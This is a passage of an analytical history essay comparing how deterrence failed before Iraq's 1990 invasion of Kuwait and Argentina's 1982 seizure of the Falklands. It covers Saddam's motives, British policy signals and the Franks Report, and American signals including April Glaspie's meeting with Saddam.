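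On 10 and 11 July the oil ministers of Iraq, Kuwait and three other Gulf states met in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, and promised to respect their quotas. Within days the Kuwaiti minister told a newspaper that Kuwait would pump as much as it liked from October. On 15 July Tariq Aziz, Iraq's foreign minister, wrote to the Arab League accusing Kuwait of stealing $2.4 billion worth of oil from Rumaila, a field that straddled the border. He called this equivalent to military aggression. The same day Ra'ad Hamdani, a brigade commander in Saddam's elite Republican Guard, received orders to move south. Two days later Saddam publicly accused Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates of joining an imperialist and Zionist conspiracy.

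Iraq's reported demands were mostly financial. It wanted $2.4 billion for oil from the Rumaila field, $12 billion for Kuwait's part in lowering oil prices, cancellation of $10 billion in debt, and a long lease on Bubiyan, a Kuwaiti island near Iraq's narrow outlet to the sea. Saddam repeated his grievances on 25 July to the American ambassador, April Glaspie, in a meeting that critics later called a "green light" for the invasion.

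Egypt arranged a final round of talks in Jeddah on 31 July. Iraq asked for another $10 billion, and the two sides failed to agree. By Saddam's account, his deputy Izzat Ibrahim al-Douri told the Kuwaitis, "you are driving me to kill you." Douri flew home on the evening of 1 August, and shortly before midnight Saddam and a handful of officials decided to remove the Kuwaiti royal family. Bazzaz wrote that they had just received intelligence that Israel had selected its targets in Iraq. If so, it can only have confirmed a course Saddam had nearly settled on, since Hamdani had sworn on 20 July to keep secret a plan to take Kuwait. The talks didn't cause the invasion, though they might still have stopped it.

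### Money, survival or conspiracy

The traditional explanation is that Saddam wanted Kuwait's oil wealth. Conquest would cancel a large debt, end the overproduction and make Iraq an oil power to match Saudi Arabia. His ministers spoke in these terms a few days after the invasion. One told him that world conditions had provided "the opportunity of a lifetime", and a military adviser praised Kuwait's access to the sea. They were flattering a man who had already decided, but they evidently thought he would enjoy hearing about gains as well as dangers.

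Gause objects that simple greed can't explain the timing, because Iraq had long claimed Kuwait and had long been strong enough to take it. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Devil Made Him Do It*, a summary of Gause's 2002 article, says Saddam might also have had nuclear weapons if he had waited a year or two. State Department analysts, however, thought in March 1990 that an Iraqi bomb was unlikely before the end of the decade. Gause's objection counts against opportunism, but financial need could still explain the timing, since oil prices fell in early 1990 and by the end of July Iraq had asked Kuwait for relief several times and got none.

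Gause bases his own explanation on the assumption that any leader's first goal is to stay in power, and he supports it by comparing 1990 with 1980. Iran was in turmoil from 1977, and its revolution wrecked the officer corps in 1979, but Iraq attacked only in September 1980, after Iran's new rulers had encouraged Iraqi Shiites to revolt and there were signs that some might. In 1990, Gause argues, Saddam again believed that foreigners were undermining him at home, this time through the economy. According to a blunter account from History News Network, Saddam had bought obedience with jobs, loans and welfare, and he and his ministers were sure that budget cuts would bring the regime down.

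Freij doubts that Saddam feared his own people. His government had used poison gas on the Kurds, and when the trade unions made trouble it dissolved them, cutting membership from 1.75 million to 7,794. This is a reasonable argument that he did not fear an uprising, but a weaker one that he did not fear a coup or assassination. Barzan drew the same distinction in his letter of September 1989. He was confident that American efforts to subvert Iraq from within would fail, but he warned Saddam that no security measures could stop a determined assassin. Saddam reportedly had his intelligence services study film of the Romanian revolution. Beyond that, there is little direct evidence that he expected to be overthrown in the summer of 1990.

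Chardell argues that Saddam's fear of a conspiracy mattered most. Saddam, he writes, concluded that Kuwait was helping the United States to weaken Iraq before an Israeli attack, and seized the country to break up the plot. Chardell makes a strong case that the fear was real. It appears in private letters, taped meetings, speeches and foreign diplomats' reports from months before the invasion. Israeli military intelligence, which had no reason to make excuses for him, told the British ambassador in August 1990 that Saddam "really believed" in a US-Israeli plot.

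That fear does not easily explain why Saddam invaded Kuwait. Occupying Kuwait would do nothing to stop Israeli aircraft from bombing Iraq, and it would make an American attack more likely. Chardell argues that Kuwait was the nearest and weakest of the supposed plotters, and that Saddam thought holding all of it would help him deter the others. But the evidence for this motive comes mostly from memoirs and from what Saddam and Aziz said after the invasion, when they had to justify it. In June and July, Iraq and Kuwait were arguing about quotas, debts and a border oilfield, and Iraq was still asking for money two days before it attacked. Saddam may have been bargaining for show, but the evidence is still too weak to support Chardell's claim that the invasion had less to do with oil wealth than with the balance of power.

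The explanations also overlap more than their proponents suggest. Ibrahim Al-Marashi, a historian who wrote a doctoral thesis on the invasion, concluded in 2012 that Saddam meant to keep Kuwait from becoming an American proxy, escape his debts and improve Iraq's position on the Gulf. Iraq's finances best explain why Saddam targeted Kuwait and why the crisis came in 1990. His belief in a plot explains why he took Kuwait's commercial selfishness for an act of war and saw no point in waiting for oil prices to recover.

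In the model set out earlier, Saddam's shortage of money and his fear of an American-led plot both lowered S, the value he placed on holding back. The shortage was real, and Kuwait could have eased it. The Argentine junta's fear of reinforcements also had some basis, since British ships were on their way. But the plot against Saddam, as far as anyone has shown, was imaginary, which made it very difficult for anyone to reassure him. In October 1989 Aziz asked the American secretary of state, James Baker, whether US agencies were trying to destabilise Iraq, and Baker assured him they were not. According to Bazzaz, Aziz thought Baker was sincere. But Baker's predecessor hadn't known about the arms sales to Iran, so Aziz suspected that the CIA might be deceiving Baker as well.

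## What Britain signalled about the Falklands

By 1982 the junta could judge from more than fifteen years of British behaviour whether London would fight for the islands. Britain had not meant most of that behaviour as a message to Argentina. The fullest account is the Franks Report, the 1983 review by a Committee of Privy Counsellors, six senior public figures chaired by Lord Franks. The committee read the Cabinet papers and every intelligence report on the islands from the start of 1981. Because these sources were British, the report's account of what Argentina concluded is often inference.

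Britain had given Argentina blunter warnings in the 1970s. In April 1975 its ambassador told Argentina's foreign minister that Britain would respond militarily to an attack. In February 1976, a week after an Argentine destroyer fired on a British research ship, a British minister went to talks in New York with instructions to make clear that Britain would defend the islands.

### Southern Thule

In December 1976 a helicopter from HMS Endurance found an Argentine party on Southern Thule, an uninhabited island that Britain claimed in the South Sandwich group. The British government asked for an explanation and protested formally in January 1977, but it did not publicise the occupation, which the British public learned about only in May 1978. Two weeks after the protest, the foreign secretary told Parliament that the time had come to explore talks with Argentina, and he turned down a proposal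 to lengthen the Falklands' runway. In a debate on the Franks Report, Margaret Thatcher, by then prime minister, asked, "What sort of a signal was that?" (Hansard, 1983).

The British government wanted to protect the talks. The Argentine government could see that it had taken British territory without being punished. British intelligence learned that Argentina had expected a stronger reaction, and had planned to remove the British scientists from South Georgia if Britain captured the party. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses threats for ministers, judged that the landing was partly a probe and that Argentina might be encouraged to go further. In 1978 Britain even proposed a scientific agreement that would have made the base legal retroactively, but the islanders objected and Britain didn't sign. Argentines were still on the island in April 1982.

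The Franks committee thought Argentina "no doubt" concluded that it could do on other empty islands what it had done on Thule. The Argentine navy's 1982 plan to leave a "scientific" party on South Georgia is better evidence of this than the committee's guess, because it copied the Thule operation. Britain's response to the seizure of an empty island was little guide to whether it would fight for the Falklands, where 1,800 people lived, but it did suggest that Britain might accept a seizure once it had happened.

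### The 1977 deployment

Britain's next move was much firmer, but Argentina probably never saw it. Before another round of talks due in December 1977, the Joint Intelligence Committee warned of a high risk that Argentina would use force if it lost hope of a negotiated transfer. Ministers sent two frigates and a nuclear-powered submarine, HMS Dreadnought, to the South Atlantic in Operation Journeyman. The submarine went close to the islands while the frigates waited about a thousand miles away. Ministers knew this force couldn't stop a determined attack, but it could deal with smaller ones.

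Some politicians involved in the operation later described it as a success. According to MercoPress (2005), David Owen, the foreign secretary in 1977, claimed that Argentina would not have invaded in 1982 if Thatcher's government had acted as robustly. James Callaghan, the prime minister in 1977, told the Commons on 30 March 1982 that when the force "became known, without fuss and publicity, a diplomatic solution followed".

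The sources disagree on the crucial question of whether Argentina knew about the force. The Franks Report says that ministers agreed to keep it secret, and that the committee found "no evidence that the Argentine Government ever came to know of its existence". This doesn't prove that Argentina didn't know. *Earlier Falklands War averted?*, a news item about files released in 2005, says that Argentina received a private warning about the submarine. MercoPress's report on the same release says that Owen insisted on such secrecy that even the crews didn't know where they were going. Callaghan's memoirs also hinted at a tip-off, but in *Ministerial Memoirs*, a minute written for Thatcher, Wicks accused him of "trying to construe history" to give that impression.

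Lawrence Freedman, the government's official historian of the conflict, agreed with Franks at a 2002 seminar of former commanders and ministers, published as *The Falklands War* (Dorman, Kandiah and Staerck, 2005). He saw the deployment as a precaution and "not an exercise in deterrence, because nobody was ever told that they were there". The evidence favours this view, and the main witness against it was defending his own record. A quiet hint might have left no trace in the files, so nobody can rule one out, but there is no good reason to assume there was one.

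The force can't have deterred Argentina if Argentina didn't know about it. In the earlier model, p is the attacker's own estimate of the chance of effective resistance. Suppose a hidden submarine raises the true chance from 10 percent to 60 percent. An attacker who still believes it is 10 percent will attack just as readily as before, and the submarine will only make the fighting bloodier.

A secret force can still be useful, because the defender can reveal it when it chooses. British ministers had this in mind when they wanted the force "available if necessary" to convince Argentina that it would meet resistance. Before talks in February 1977, the defence secretary had agreed that Ted Rowlands, the minister conducting them, could mention a naval group crossing the Atlantic if Argentina threatened force, provided that Rowlands checked with him first. Rowlands never needed to mention it. But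 holding a threat in reserve works only against an opponent who gives some warning, so it cannot deter a surprise attack.

The calm of late 1977 has other explanations too. In February, nine months before the ships sailed, British intelligence had reported that the Argentine navy had shelved its invasion plan because it couldn't count on support from the Third World or the communist states. Argentina also got a working group on sovereignty at the December talks, which it had wanted.

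On 5 March 1982 Lord Carrington, Thatcher's foreign secretary, held a short meeting about Argentina's increasingly threatening tone. At the end an official told him about the 1977 force. Carrington asked whether the Argentines had known about it. When he heard that they hadn't, he dropped the subject. A secret deployment was indeed a poor precedent for deterrence, but he didn't ask whether an open one might work. He told the Franks committee that he had feared news of any deployment would wreck the talks, and that with hindsight he wished he had sent a submarine sooner. Surface ships needed about three weeks to reach the islands and submarines about two, so 5 March was close to the last date a mixed force could have sailed in time.

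### Leaseback

By 1977 Callaghan's ministers expected to end up proposing some form of leaseback, but they put off raising it. Thatcher's government adopted the idea in 1980, and Nicholas Ridley, a junior foreign minister, went to the islands that November to gauge support for it. He found a substantial minority against it and most islanders undecided.

On 2 December 1980 Ridley promised the Commons that any settlement would need the consent of both the islanders and Parliament, but members on all sides attacked him. Julian Amery, a Conservative, said it was nearly always a mistake "to get rid of real estate for nothing". Only one member, Labour's Frank Hooley, asked whether 1,800 islanders should take precedence over 55 million people in Britain. The islands' council then asked for a freeze on the dispute, which Argentina rejected outright in February 1981.

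Ridley and his officials still thought leaseback was the only workable solution, and in mid-1981 they proposed a public campaign to explain the drawbacks of the alternatives to the islanders and British voters. Carrington refused in September because he thought his colleagues would never agree to it and that it would backfire. He decided instead to invite Argentina to make proposals. Anthony Williams, the ambassador in Buenos Aires, protested that this amounted to no strategy beyond "a general Micawberism", after the Dickens character who is always waiting for something to turn up. Williams thought that if Britain could no longer negotiate seriously about sovereignty, it should say so and face the consequences.

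Officials in London saw all this as patience with a small community that had a right to be consulted. It looked different in Buenos Aires, because Britain had first said in 1967 that it might cede sovereignty and had returned to the idea several times since. After meeting Carrington in September 1981, Argentina's foreign minister told the press that Carrington had called the status quo "difficult to sustain". An Argentine official could reasonably conclude that the British government didn't much want the islands but would never manage to hand them over.

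Together, these two beliefs were dangerous. The first lowered p, because a country that has offered to give up a territory seems less likely to fight for it. The second lowered S, the value of waiting, because the talks were no longer making progress. Britain could have avoided the first effect by never raising leaseback, or the second by carrying it through.

### The cuts of 1981

Thatcher's defence secretary, John Nott, reviewed the armed forces in 1981 with the Soviet Union in mind. He cut the surface fleet, arranged to sell the aircraft carrier HMS Invincible, and decided to withdraw Endurance at the end of its 1981–82 season. Endurance carried two 20 mm guns and two helicopters armed with missiles. It spent only the southern summer in the area, but no other Royal Navy ship was there regularly.

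Carrington objected in a letter to Nott on 5 June 1981, before the announcement, that both the islanders and Argentina would read any reduction as a weaker commitment to defend the islands. The government confirmed the decision in Parliament on 30 June. Carrington tried again on 22 January 1982, by which time more than 150 MPs had signed a motion about the ship. Nott refused on 3 February, pointing out that the marines would stay, and Thatcher told the Commons on 9 February that other claims on the defence budget came first. Carrington wrote once more on 17 February. On 26 March, the day the junta ordered the invasion, Nott's ministry agreed to keep the ship there for the time being.

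There is direct evidence of how Argentina read the signal. In July 1981 several Argentine newspapers reported that Britain was "abandoning the protection of the Falkland Islands". An intelligence report that September quoted an Argentine diplomatic view that the withdrawal was a deliberate political gesture. Britain was withdrawing only to save money, but Argentines could not believe it would do something with such large implications for that reason.

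Thatcher replied in the Hansard debate that Endurance had deterred neither the shooting at the research ship in 1976 nor the invasion itself. This is true and shows how little the ship could do in a fight, but it doesn't answer Carrington's point. If Britain wouldn't pay for one lightly armed ship, an observer could fairly ask what it would do to recover the islands. The cuts to the main fleet sent a more mixed signal. They suggested that Britain was losing interest in distant wars, but, as the Rattenbach Report pointed out, they also gave Argentina a reason to wait.

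The British Nationality Act of 1981 was another such signal, though the evidence that it mattered is thinner. Parliament passed it to tidy up citizenship and immigration law, but it denied full British citizenship to islanders who lacked close enough family ties to Britain, such as a grandparent born there. The Act angered the islanders, and their governor reported that it had deepened their suspicions of the British government. The Franks committee thought that the Act, continued arms sales to Argentina and the training of Argentine officers in Britain "may" also have cast doubt on Britain's commitment. The committee cites no Argentine who doubted that commitment because of the Act. Argentines could easily have done so, though, since the government was saying that the islanders' wishes came first while denying some of them full citizenship.

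### The garrison as a tripwire

Britain first stationed marines on the islands in 1965, and within a year had cut them to one officer and five men. In September 1966 twenty armed young Argentines hijacked an airliner and landed it on the racecourse at Port Stanley. Britain then restored the detachment to a platoon and kept it at about that size, with 42 marines in 1981. The marines were there to deal with adventurers like the hijackers. From about 1975 British officials saw the Argentine armed forces as a growing threat, but Britain didn't enlarge the garrison.

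Nott said at the 2002 seminar that he didn't think he had ever thought about deterring an invasion of the islands. *The Falklands and the War of Reagan's Ear* (2013), a US Air Force research paper, therefore gives Britain too much credit when it describes the British posture as a tripwire strategy that brought on the invasion it was supposed to prevent. The marines resembled a tripwire only because they were the sole force between Argentina and Port Stanley.

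The marines were also a less convincing tripwire than the Berlin garrison, for two reasons. First, an attack on Berlin would almost certainly have killed American, British and French soldiers, whereas a large enough force could hope to capture the small Falklands garrison alive. Argentina did so, even though Britain had doubled the garrison in late March. Second, a tripwire needs a larger force ready to respond. The Chiefs of Staff, Britain's senior commanders, advised in September 1981 that there could be "no certainty" of retaking the islands, and in February 1982 a senior officer reported that the defence ministry had no enthusiasm for detailed planning. The paper's claim that the tripwire precipitated the invasion also fits the dates badly, since the marines had been there for 17 years. The junta hurried because it faced the prospect of more marines arriving, with warships.

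Britain went to war after the garrison fell. It's hard to tell whether the capture of the marines mattered to that decision, because the occupation of a British community might have been reason enough.

### Neither transfer nor defence

These signals reflected a contradiction in British policy. Britain would not transfer the islands without the islanders' consent, which they refused to give, but it would not pay to defend them either. The Chiefs of Staff estimated in 1981 that deterring a full invasion would take an aircraft carrier, four destroyers or frigates, perhaps a nuclear submarine, and enough troops to bring the garrison up to a brigade. They added that sending such a force might provoke the attack. A runway long enough for jets from South Africa would have cost about £16 million, and bad weather could still have closed it. On 29 March 1982, three days after the junta's order to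 invade, the Treasury refused to pay for replacement air and sea services from its contingency reserve.

Each refusal made sense on its own. Freedman told the 2002 seminar that Callaghan regarded the islands as a problem no government could solve, so success meant passing it on to the next one. This worked for years because Britain relied less on threats than on Argentina's hope that talks would succeed. The Joint Intelligence Committee said in 1977, 1979 and 1981 that Argentina would probably hold back as long as it believed Britain was negotiating seriously about sovereignty, and that there was a high risk it would use force if it stopped believing this. In the model's terms, talks kept S high, so a low p didn't matter much.

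After September 1981 Britain had nothing left to offer in the talks and put nothing in their place. Its mistake was to let the talks run down without strengthening the islands' defences. Openly refusing to transfer sovereignty and stationing a real garrison would have been expensive, and the islanders would have seen a transfer as a betrayal, but either policy would have been more stable.

### The late warnings

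Once the crisis over South Georgia began, Britain did issue warnings. On 23 March 1982 Richard Luce, Ridley's successor, told the Commons that any British government had a duty to defend the islanders "to the best of their ability". Two days later the ambassador told Costa Méndez, the Argentine foreign minister, that Britain was committed to defending its sovereignty "in South Georgia as elsewhere", but added in the same message that it did not wish to escalate. Officials privately told ministers the same day that Britain was in no position to win a military confrontation.

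Ministers ordered the first submarine south on 29 March. It would not arrive until about 13 April, but by 31 March the British press had reported that a submarine had sailed, and Argentine papers gave the news great prominence. The news gave the junta a reason to act before the submarine arrived. In 1977, the submarine had already been in place, and Argentina probably hadn't known about it.

Ministers also considered sending seven warships that were exercising off Gibraltar. On 30 March Carrington and a defence minister advised Thatcher against preparing a larger force. They thought it would be highly provocative unless Argentina was getting ready to invade, "of which there was no sign".

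The first firm intelligence of an invasion reached Nott the next evening. Thatcher wrote to President Ronald Reagan that Britain "could not acquiesce" in an occupation. She asked him to press Galtieri for an assurance that there would be no landing, and said he could promise that Britain would not start any fighting. She did not threaten to retake the islands. She later told the Franks committee that she couldn't have gone further without the Cabinet's approval and the Chiefs' advice on whether retaking them was possible. At a meeting on the evening the intelligence arrived, the head of the navy described a force that could probably retake them, but the Cabinet agreed to send one only on 2 April, after the landing.

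The junta misjudged Britain, but reading British signals better in March would not have revealed how Britain would respond, because ministers had not yet decided.

The clearest warning came from Reagan. Galtieri at first refused his call on 1 April, then took it later that night, hours before the landing. Reagan told him forcefully that an attack would be a cause for war for Britain and would damage Argentina's relations with the United States. He offered to send Vice-President George Bush to Buenos Aires to help find a settlement, but Galtieri declined. The junta's deadline for cancelling the invasion had passed at 6 p.m. the day before. Galtieri could still have recalled the fleet, but he would have had nothing to show for it, and British submarines were already on their way, which would have made a second attempt much harder. The failure of Reagan's call is therefore weak evidence of what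 the same warning might have achieved in February.

### The Franks verdict and its critics

The Franks Report criticises ministers for announcing the withdrawal of Endurance and for not reversing the decision as the situation worsened in late 1981. It says Foreign Office officials should have alerted ministers more effectively after Argentina's threatening statement of 1 March 1982. It calls the intelligence machinery "too passive", as it completed no new assessment of the threat between July 1981 and the eve of the invasion. It also criticises the Cabinet's defence committee for not meeting about the islands between January 1981 and 1 April 1982.

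The Franks Report nevertheless concludes in its last paragraph that the committee would not be justified in attaching "any criticism or blame" to the government for the junta's decision to invade. Callaghan told the Commons that Lord Franks had painted a fine picture for 338 paragraphs and then thrown a bucket of whitewash over it.

He had a point. The committee reasoned that nobody could know whether different British actions would have prevented the invasion. That is a good reason not to say that the government caused it, but it doesn't excuse neglecting sensible precautions. In the Hansard debate, Thatcher defended the government by saying that ministers had discussed the islands collectively eight times while forming their policy, and that the defence committee met 18 times in 1981. Those 18 meetings weaken her case, since they show that ministers had time to discuss the islands again.

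Later evidence also weakens the committee's finding that Britain "could not" have had earlier warning. The committee reasoned that the junta probably gave the order on 31 March or 1 April. The junta's minutes, which the committee didn't have, show that it gave the order on 26 March and kept an option to cancel. That left five days in which better intelligence might have detected the order. The committee also found that Britain had no coverage of Argentine military movements and no satellite photographs of them. Its refusal to judge ministers by hindsight is better supported, because Argentina had been making threats for years and the secret reports of early March 1982 were mostly reassuring.

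The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow gave a harsher account in his 1983 article "Miscalculation in the South Atlantic". He argued that both governments believed what they needed to believe. British leaders disliked both of their real choices, so they persuaded themselves that more talks would keep Argentina quiet. The junta needed the islands and persuaded itself that Britain would accept their loss. The Critic draws on Lebow's article to argue that Britain had plenty of intelligence about Argentine preparations.

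The miscalculations on both sides are well documented. British officials expected Argentina to cut the islands' air service and go to the UN before using force, and to do nothing drastic before the second half of the year. A British intelligence report from mid-March said that senior Argentine naval officers thought an invasion would be fairly simple and that Britain would not prevent it. McClure finds that the junta did not expect a full-scale counter-invasion.

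Lebow's psychological explanation is harder to establish. An official with no wish to deceive himself might have made the same forecast, because Argentina had threatened force before and then gone back to talking. The British record fits Lebow's explanation best after September 1981. By then Williams and Ridley had both explained where the policy was heading, and ministers put off discussing it.

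Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen reply that the two governments bargained for weeks after the landing, had time to correct any misperceptions, and fought anyway. This is a fair objection to explaining the whole war as a misunderstanding. But it doesn't apply to the failure of deterrence, because deterrence had already failed on 2 April, before the fleet sailed.

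## What the United States signalled about Kuwait

Iraq received most of the American signals about Kuwait in the last two weeks of July 1990, whereas Argentina had more than fifteen years of British behaviour to judge by. American officials sent many of these signals deliberately, which British officials had seldom done before the crisis of March 1982.

The policy behind these signals dated from October 1989, when the Bush administration issued NSD 26, a directive on the Persian Gulf. Officials were to seek normal relations with Iraq and use trade and reconstruction contracts to moderate Saddam's behaviour. Robert Gates, then deputy national security adviser, hoped at best for a more predictable dictator, like Hafez al-Assad of Syria, according to Mazarr and colleagues. In the same directive, the administration declared the security of friendly Gulf states vital to the United States. Until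 Iraqi troops moved towards Kuwait, officials did not have to choose between these aims.

### From 18 July to 1 August

Mazarr and colleagues list most of the signals by date. The others come from *Washington Watch* (1991), an article in MERIP's magazine on Middle Eastern politics, and from the Los Angeles Times' *Perot Claim on Orders for U.S. Envoy to Iraq Denied* (1992).

| Date | Firm | Soft |
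|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The State Department says it will support the self-defence of friends in the Gulf | |
| 23–24 July | The United States sends two tanker aircraft and a transport plane to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and moves six warships | The White House denies that ships in the Gulf are on alert |
| 24 July | Secretary of State James Baker tells ambassadors that using force would violate UN principles | Baker takes no position on the border, and his spokeswoman says there is no defence treaty with Kuwait |
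| 25 July | Ambassador April Glaspie asks Saddam what he intends | She tells him that the United States has no opinion on his border dispute |
| 28 July | Congress votes for sanctions on Iraq, and Bush writes to Saddam of "fundamental concerns" | The White House opposes the sanctions, and Bush writes of friendship |
| 31 July | | Assistant Secretary of State John Kelly tells Congress that there is no formal commitment to defend Kuwait |
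| 1 August | Kelly tells Iraq's ambassador that matters are "extremely serious" | |

Even the officials who took a firm line did not commit the United States to fight for Kuwait. On 18 July the State Department promised to support the "individual and collective self-defense" of its Gulf friends, which could mean sending an army or selling missiles. Six days later, when a reporter asked whether the United States had any agreement to defend Kuwait, the department's spokeswoman, Margaret Tutwiler, correctly replied that there were "no special defense or security commitments to Kuwait".

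The naval exercise, called Ivory Justice, was the strongest signal, but it took place with the UAE, at the other end of the Gulf. The UAE had asked for tanker aircraft to refuel its Mirage fighter-bombers and extend their range. The exercise was certainly unusual, and press reports that the U.S. Department of Defense (1996) later collected describe it as rare. MERIP seems to be wrong to call it the first joint operation by American and Gulf forces, because American forces had exercised with Kuwait in 1989. American officials believed the exercise showed that they were willing to use force, but the White House then weakened the signal by denying that there was an alert. Mazarr and colleagues attribute the denial partly to General Colin Powell, the country's most senior officer, who disliked using the military to send diplomatic messages.

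Kelly's testimony on 31 July may have done more damage. Lee Hamilton, who chaired the House subcommittee on Europe and the Middle East, asked him in public whether the United States had a treaty obliging it to defend Kuwait, and Kelly said no. ADST's *A Bum Rap for April Glaspie* (2016), a collection of diplomats' recollections, quotes Joseph Wilson, Glaspie's deputy in Baghdad, calling this "the defining moment". In September Hamilton blamed Kelly for failing to send a firm signal, although Kelly had answered his question truthfully. A listener in Baghdad could easily have taken the lack of a treaty to mean that the United States would not intervene, though it soon did.

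Members of Congress also sent signals. On 25 July, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan chaired the confirmation hearing of Edward Gnehm, the next ambassador to Kuwait. Gnehm recalled in an interview published by ADST (2017) that Iraqi diplomats and journalists were in the room when Moynihan suggested dividing Kuwait between Iraq and Saudi Arabia. Gnehm replied that he would then have no country to be ambassador to, and Moynihan agreed that it was a bad idea. Three days after the hearing, Congress voted to punish Iraq.

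Bush could have cleared up the confusion himself. In his message of 28 July he cautioned Saddam against using force, but he didn't refer directly to Kuwait, and he repeated his wish for better relations. Mazarr and colleagues cite a newspaper report that the Pentagon objected to the message. White House staff also prepared notes for Bush to telephone Saddam and warn him against invading, but the catalogue of the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Gulf War* papers lists them as "not used". Reagan did telephone Galtieri in 1982, but too late to prevent the invasion.

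### Why Washington held back

Most American officials thought Saddam was bluffing. On 21 July the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) judged that the troop movements were probably meant to raise oil prices through intimidation. This was a reasonable view, because Saddam did want money and his threats seemed to be working. At an OPEC meeting in Geneva on 26 and 27 July, Kuwait agreed to support raising the oil price from $18 to $21 a barrel and to cut its own output by a quarter. But Saddam kept sending troops to the border, where Iraq had some 30,000 to 35,000 on 25 July and about 100,000 by the end of the month. On 29 July Iraq put its air defences on a war footing.

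Even officials who expected an attack mostly expected a small one. On 31 July the National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments for the American intelligence agencies, thought Iraq would probably attack but would stop at the Rumaila oilfield and some islands. Gnehm wrote in his notes at the time that, as far as he knew, nobody in a responsible position had considered that Saddam might take the whole country.

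This mistake affected what Washington was prepared to threaten. Senior officials believed that neither Arab nor American opinion would support sending troops to undo a small seizure. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who later commanded the coalition forces, said before the invasion that the United States shouldn't do "a damn thing" if Iraq took only a small part of Kuwait. Officials were unlikely to threaten war over a border seizure they might tolerate, and because they didn't expect Iraq to take the whole country, they saw no need to threaten war over that either.

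Most friendly Arab governments also asked the United States to stay out of what they considered an Arab dispute. Kuwait turned down an American offer of joint exercises because it feared provoking Saddam. King Hussein of Jordan and President Hosni Mubarak of Egypt were still telling Washington on 31 July that Saddam was only blustering, according to Baker's memoirs, quoted in *When Will We Listen?* (Mitzel 1997), a paper for the US Air War College. The American embassy in Baghdad called Arab diplomacy "our best bet" in a telegram listed by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation.

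Mubarak was confident because of a promise Saddam had made him by telephone on 25 July. By Iraq's account, Saddam promised to do nothing until Iraqi and Kuwaiti negotiators had met, and to hold back after that only if there was hope of a solution. Gnehm remembered Mubarak telling Washington simply that there would be no military action. When Wilson protested after the invasion that Saddam had broken his word, Foreign Minister Tariq Aziz replied that the promise had lapsed because the talks had failed.

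Charles Allen, the CIA officer responsible for warning of wars, told the White House on 25 July that there was a 60 percent chance of an invasion. He later told Mitzel that the Iraqi force was much larger than Saddam needed to seize Kuwait's part of Rumaila. Walter Lang, the DIA's senior Iraq analyst, gave a similar warning. Senior officials dismissed both warnings and relied on the Arab leaders' personal judgement of Saddam. Mazarr and colleagues add that to accept the warnings, officials would have had to admit that years of American policy had been badly mistaken. That may be so, but the Arab leaders' assurances and Kuwait's concessions in Geneva were reason enough to doubt that Iraq would invade. They were weaker reasons for not warning Saddam plainly, since even a 40 percent chance of invasion would have justified doing so.

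Mitzel goes further and argues that Saddam's speeches and the Iraqi press had made it almost certain by 17 July that Iraq would invade. That argument relies too much on hindsight, because Saddam used violent language about several countries that summer and invaded only one of them. Allen told Mitzel that the speeches weren't central to his analysis, which he had based mainly on images showing how many troops Iraq was moving and where. Mitzel is more persuasive in disputing the common belief that Arab states did not invade one another. Britain had taken an Iraqi threat to Kuwait seriously in 1961 and sent troops before Iraq could act.

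### What Glaspie told Saddam

Saddam summoned Glaspie for the first time on 25 July, without notice. She went to the Foreign Ministry expecting to see Aziz, and a car took her on to Saddam. She had no written instructions for the meeting. Her closest guidance was from the day before, when Baker had instructed ambassadors in a cable to stay neutral on where the border ran and to treat the use of force as a breach of UN principles.

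What Glaspie told Saddam is known from an Iraqi transcript, her own cable of the same day, and her later testimony to the Senate. The New York Times' *Excerpts From Iraqi Document on Meeting with U.S. Envoy* (1990) made public her most famous sentence, "we have no opinion on the Arab-Arab conflicts", which she applied to Iraq's border dispute with Kuwait. According to the transcript, she added that Baker had told his spokesmen to stress this point, and that she hoped Saddam could settle the matter through the head of the Arab League or Mubarak. She then raised the "massive troops" in the south. She said they would normally be none of America's business, but that Iraq had described Kuwait's conduct as equivalent to military aggression, and she asked "in the spirit of friendship" about Saddam's intentions.

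Her cable, which became public in 1998, matches much of this, so Iraq didn't invent the conversation. *Glaspie Memo Vindicates Her, Shows Saddam's Thinking* (Cole, 2011) quotes her question at greater length. She mentioned the Republican Guard units by name and asked, "what are your intentions?" According to the Los Angeles Times' description of the cable, she also told Saddam that Bush hoped for a peaceful settlement, which is more explicit than her reference to mediators in the Iraqi excerpts. Gnehm believed that Iraq released its version to cause arguments in Washington and damage American credibility in the region. Even if he was right about the motive, the most damaging sentence in it was close to what Glaspie herself reported.

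Cole argues that Glaspie was neutral only about exactly where the border ran, so nobody could have taken her neutrality as permission to conquer Kuwait. Baker's cable supports this as a description of American policy, but Glaspie's wording was looser. In her own cable, she reported telling Saddam that the United States took no position on "these Arab affairs" (quoted in World Socialist Web Site, 2011). Neutrality about the border was also less reassuring when Iraq had just moved tens of thousands of soldiers up to it. Still, by asking about the troops, Glaspie let Saddam know that Washington had noticed them and was worried.

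In March 1991 Glaspie gave the Senate a much bolder account, testifying that she had told Saddam it was "emphatically our business" that the two countries settle their dispute without violence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Glaspie Says She Warned Hussein on Kuwait Issue*, she also said she had firmly warned him that the United States was prepared to intervene, which left him "flummoxed". Neither the Iraqi excerpts nor the newspaper's description of her cable includes such a warning. The American Journalism Review, which obtained the cable, used it to challenge a different part of her testimony, about her criticism of an American television programme.

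Wilson partly defended Glaspie on the grounds that ambassadors' cables normally concentrate on what the other side said, so she may have spoken more firmly than she reported. But after the meeting she advised Washington not to criticise Saddam in public, and she thought the exercise with the UAE had been warning enough. On the evidence from July 1990, she repeated existing policy and made its neutrality clearer than its opposition to force. Wilson pointed out that she had no authority to threaten bombing, and Bush and Baker were responsible for the decision to say so little.

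### The green-light thesis

Glaspie's critics accused her of giving Saddam a "green light" to invade. The strong form of this claim, that he wanted American permission and thought he had received it, is unlikely given the dates. The Republican Guard had started moving south ten days before the meeting, and at least one of its commanders already knew of a plan to take Kuwait. Glaspie may have removed a last doubt, but the preparations had already begun. Aziz later insisted that Iraq hadn't been looking for a signal of any kind and knew American policy perfectly well. His word alone is weak evidence, because he would hardly have wanted to admit that an ambassador's remark had misled his government.

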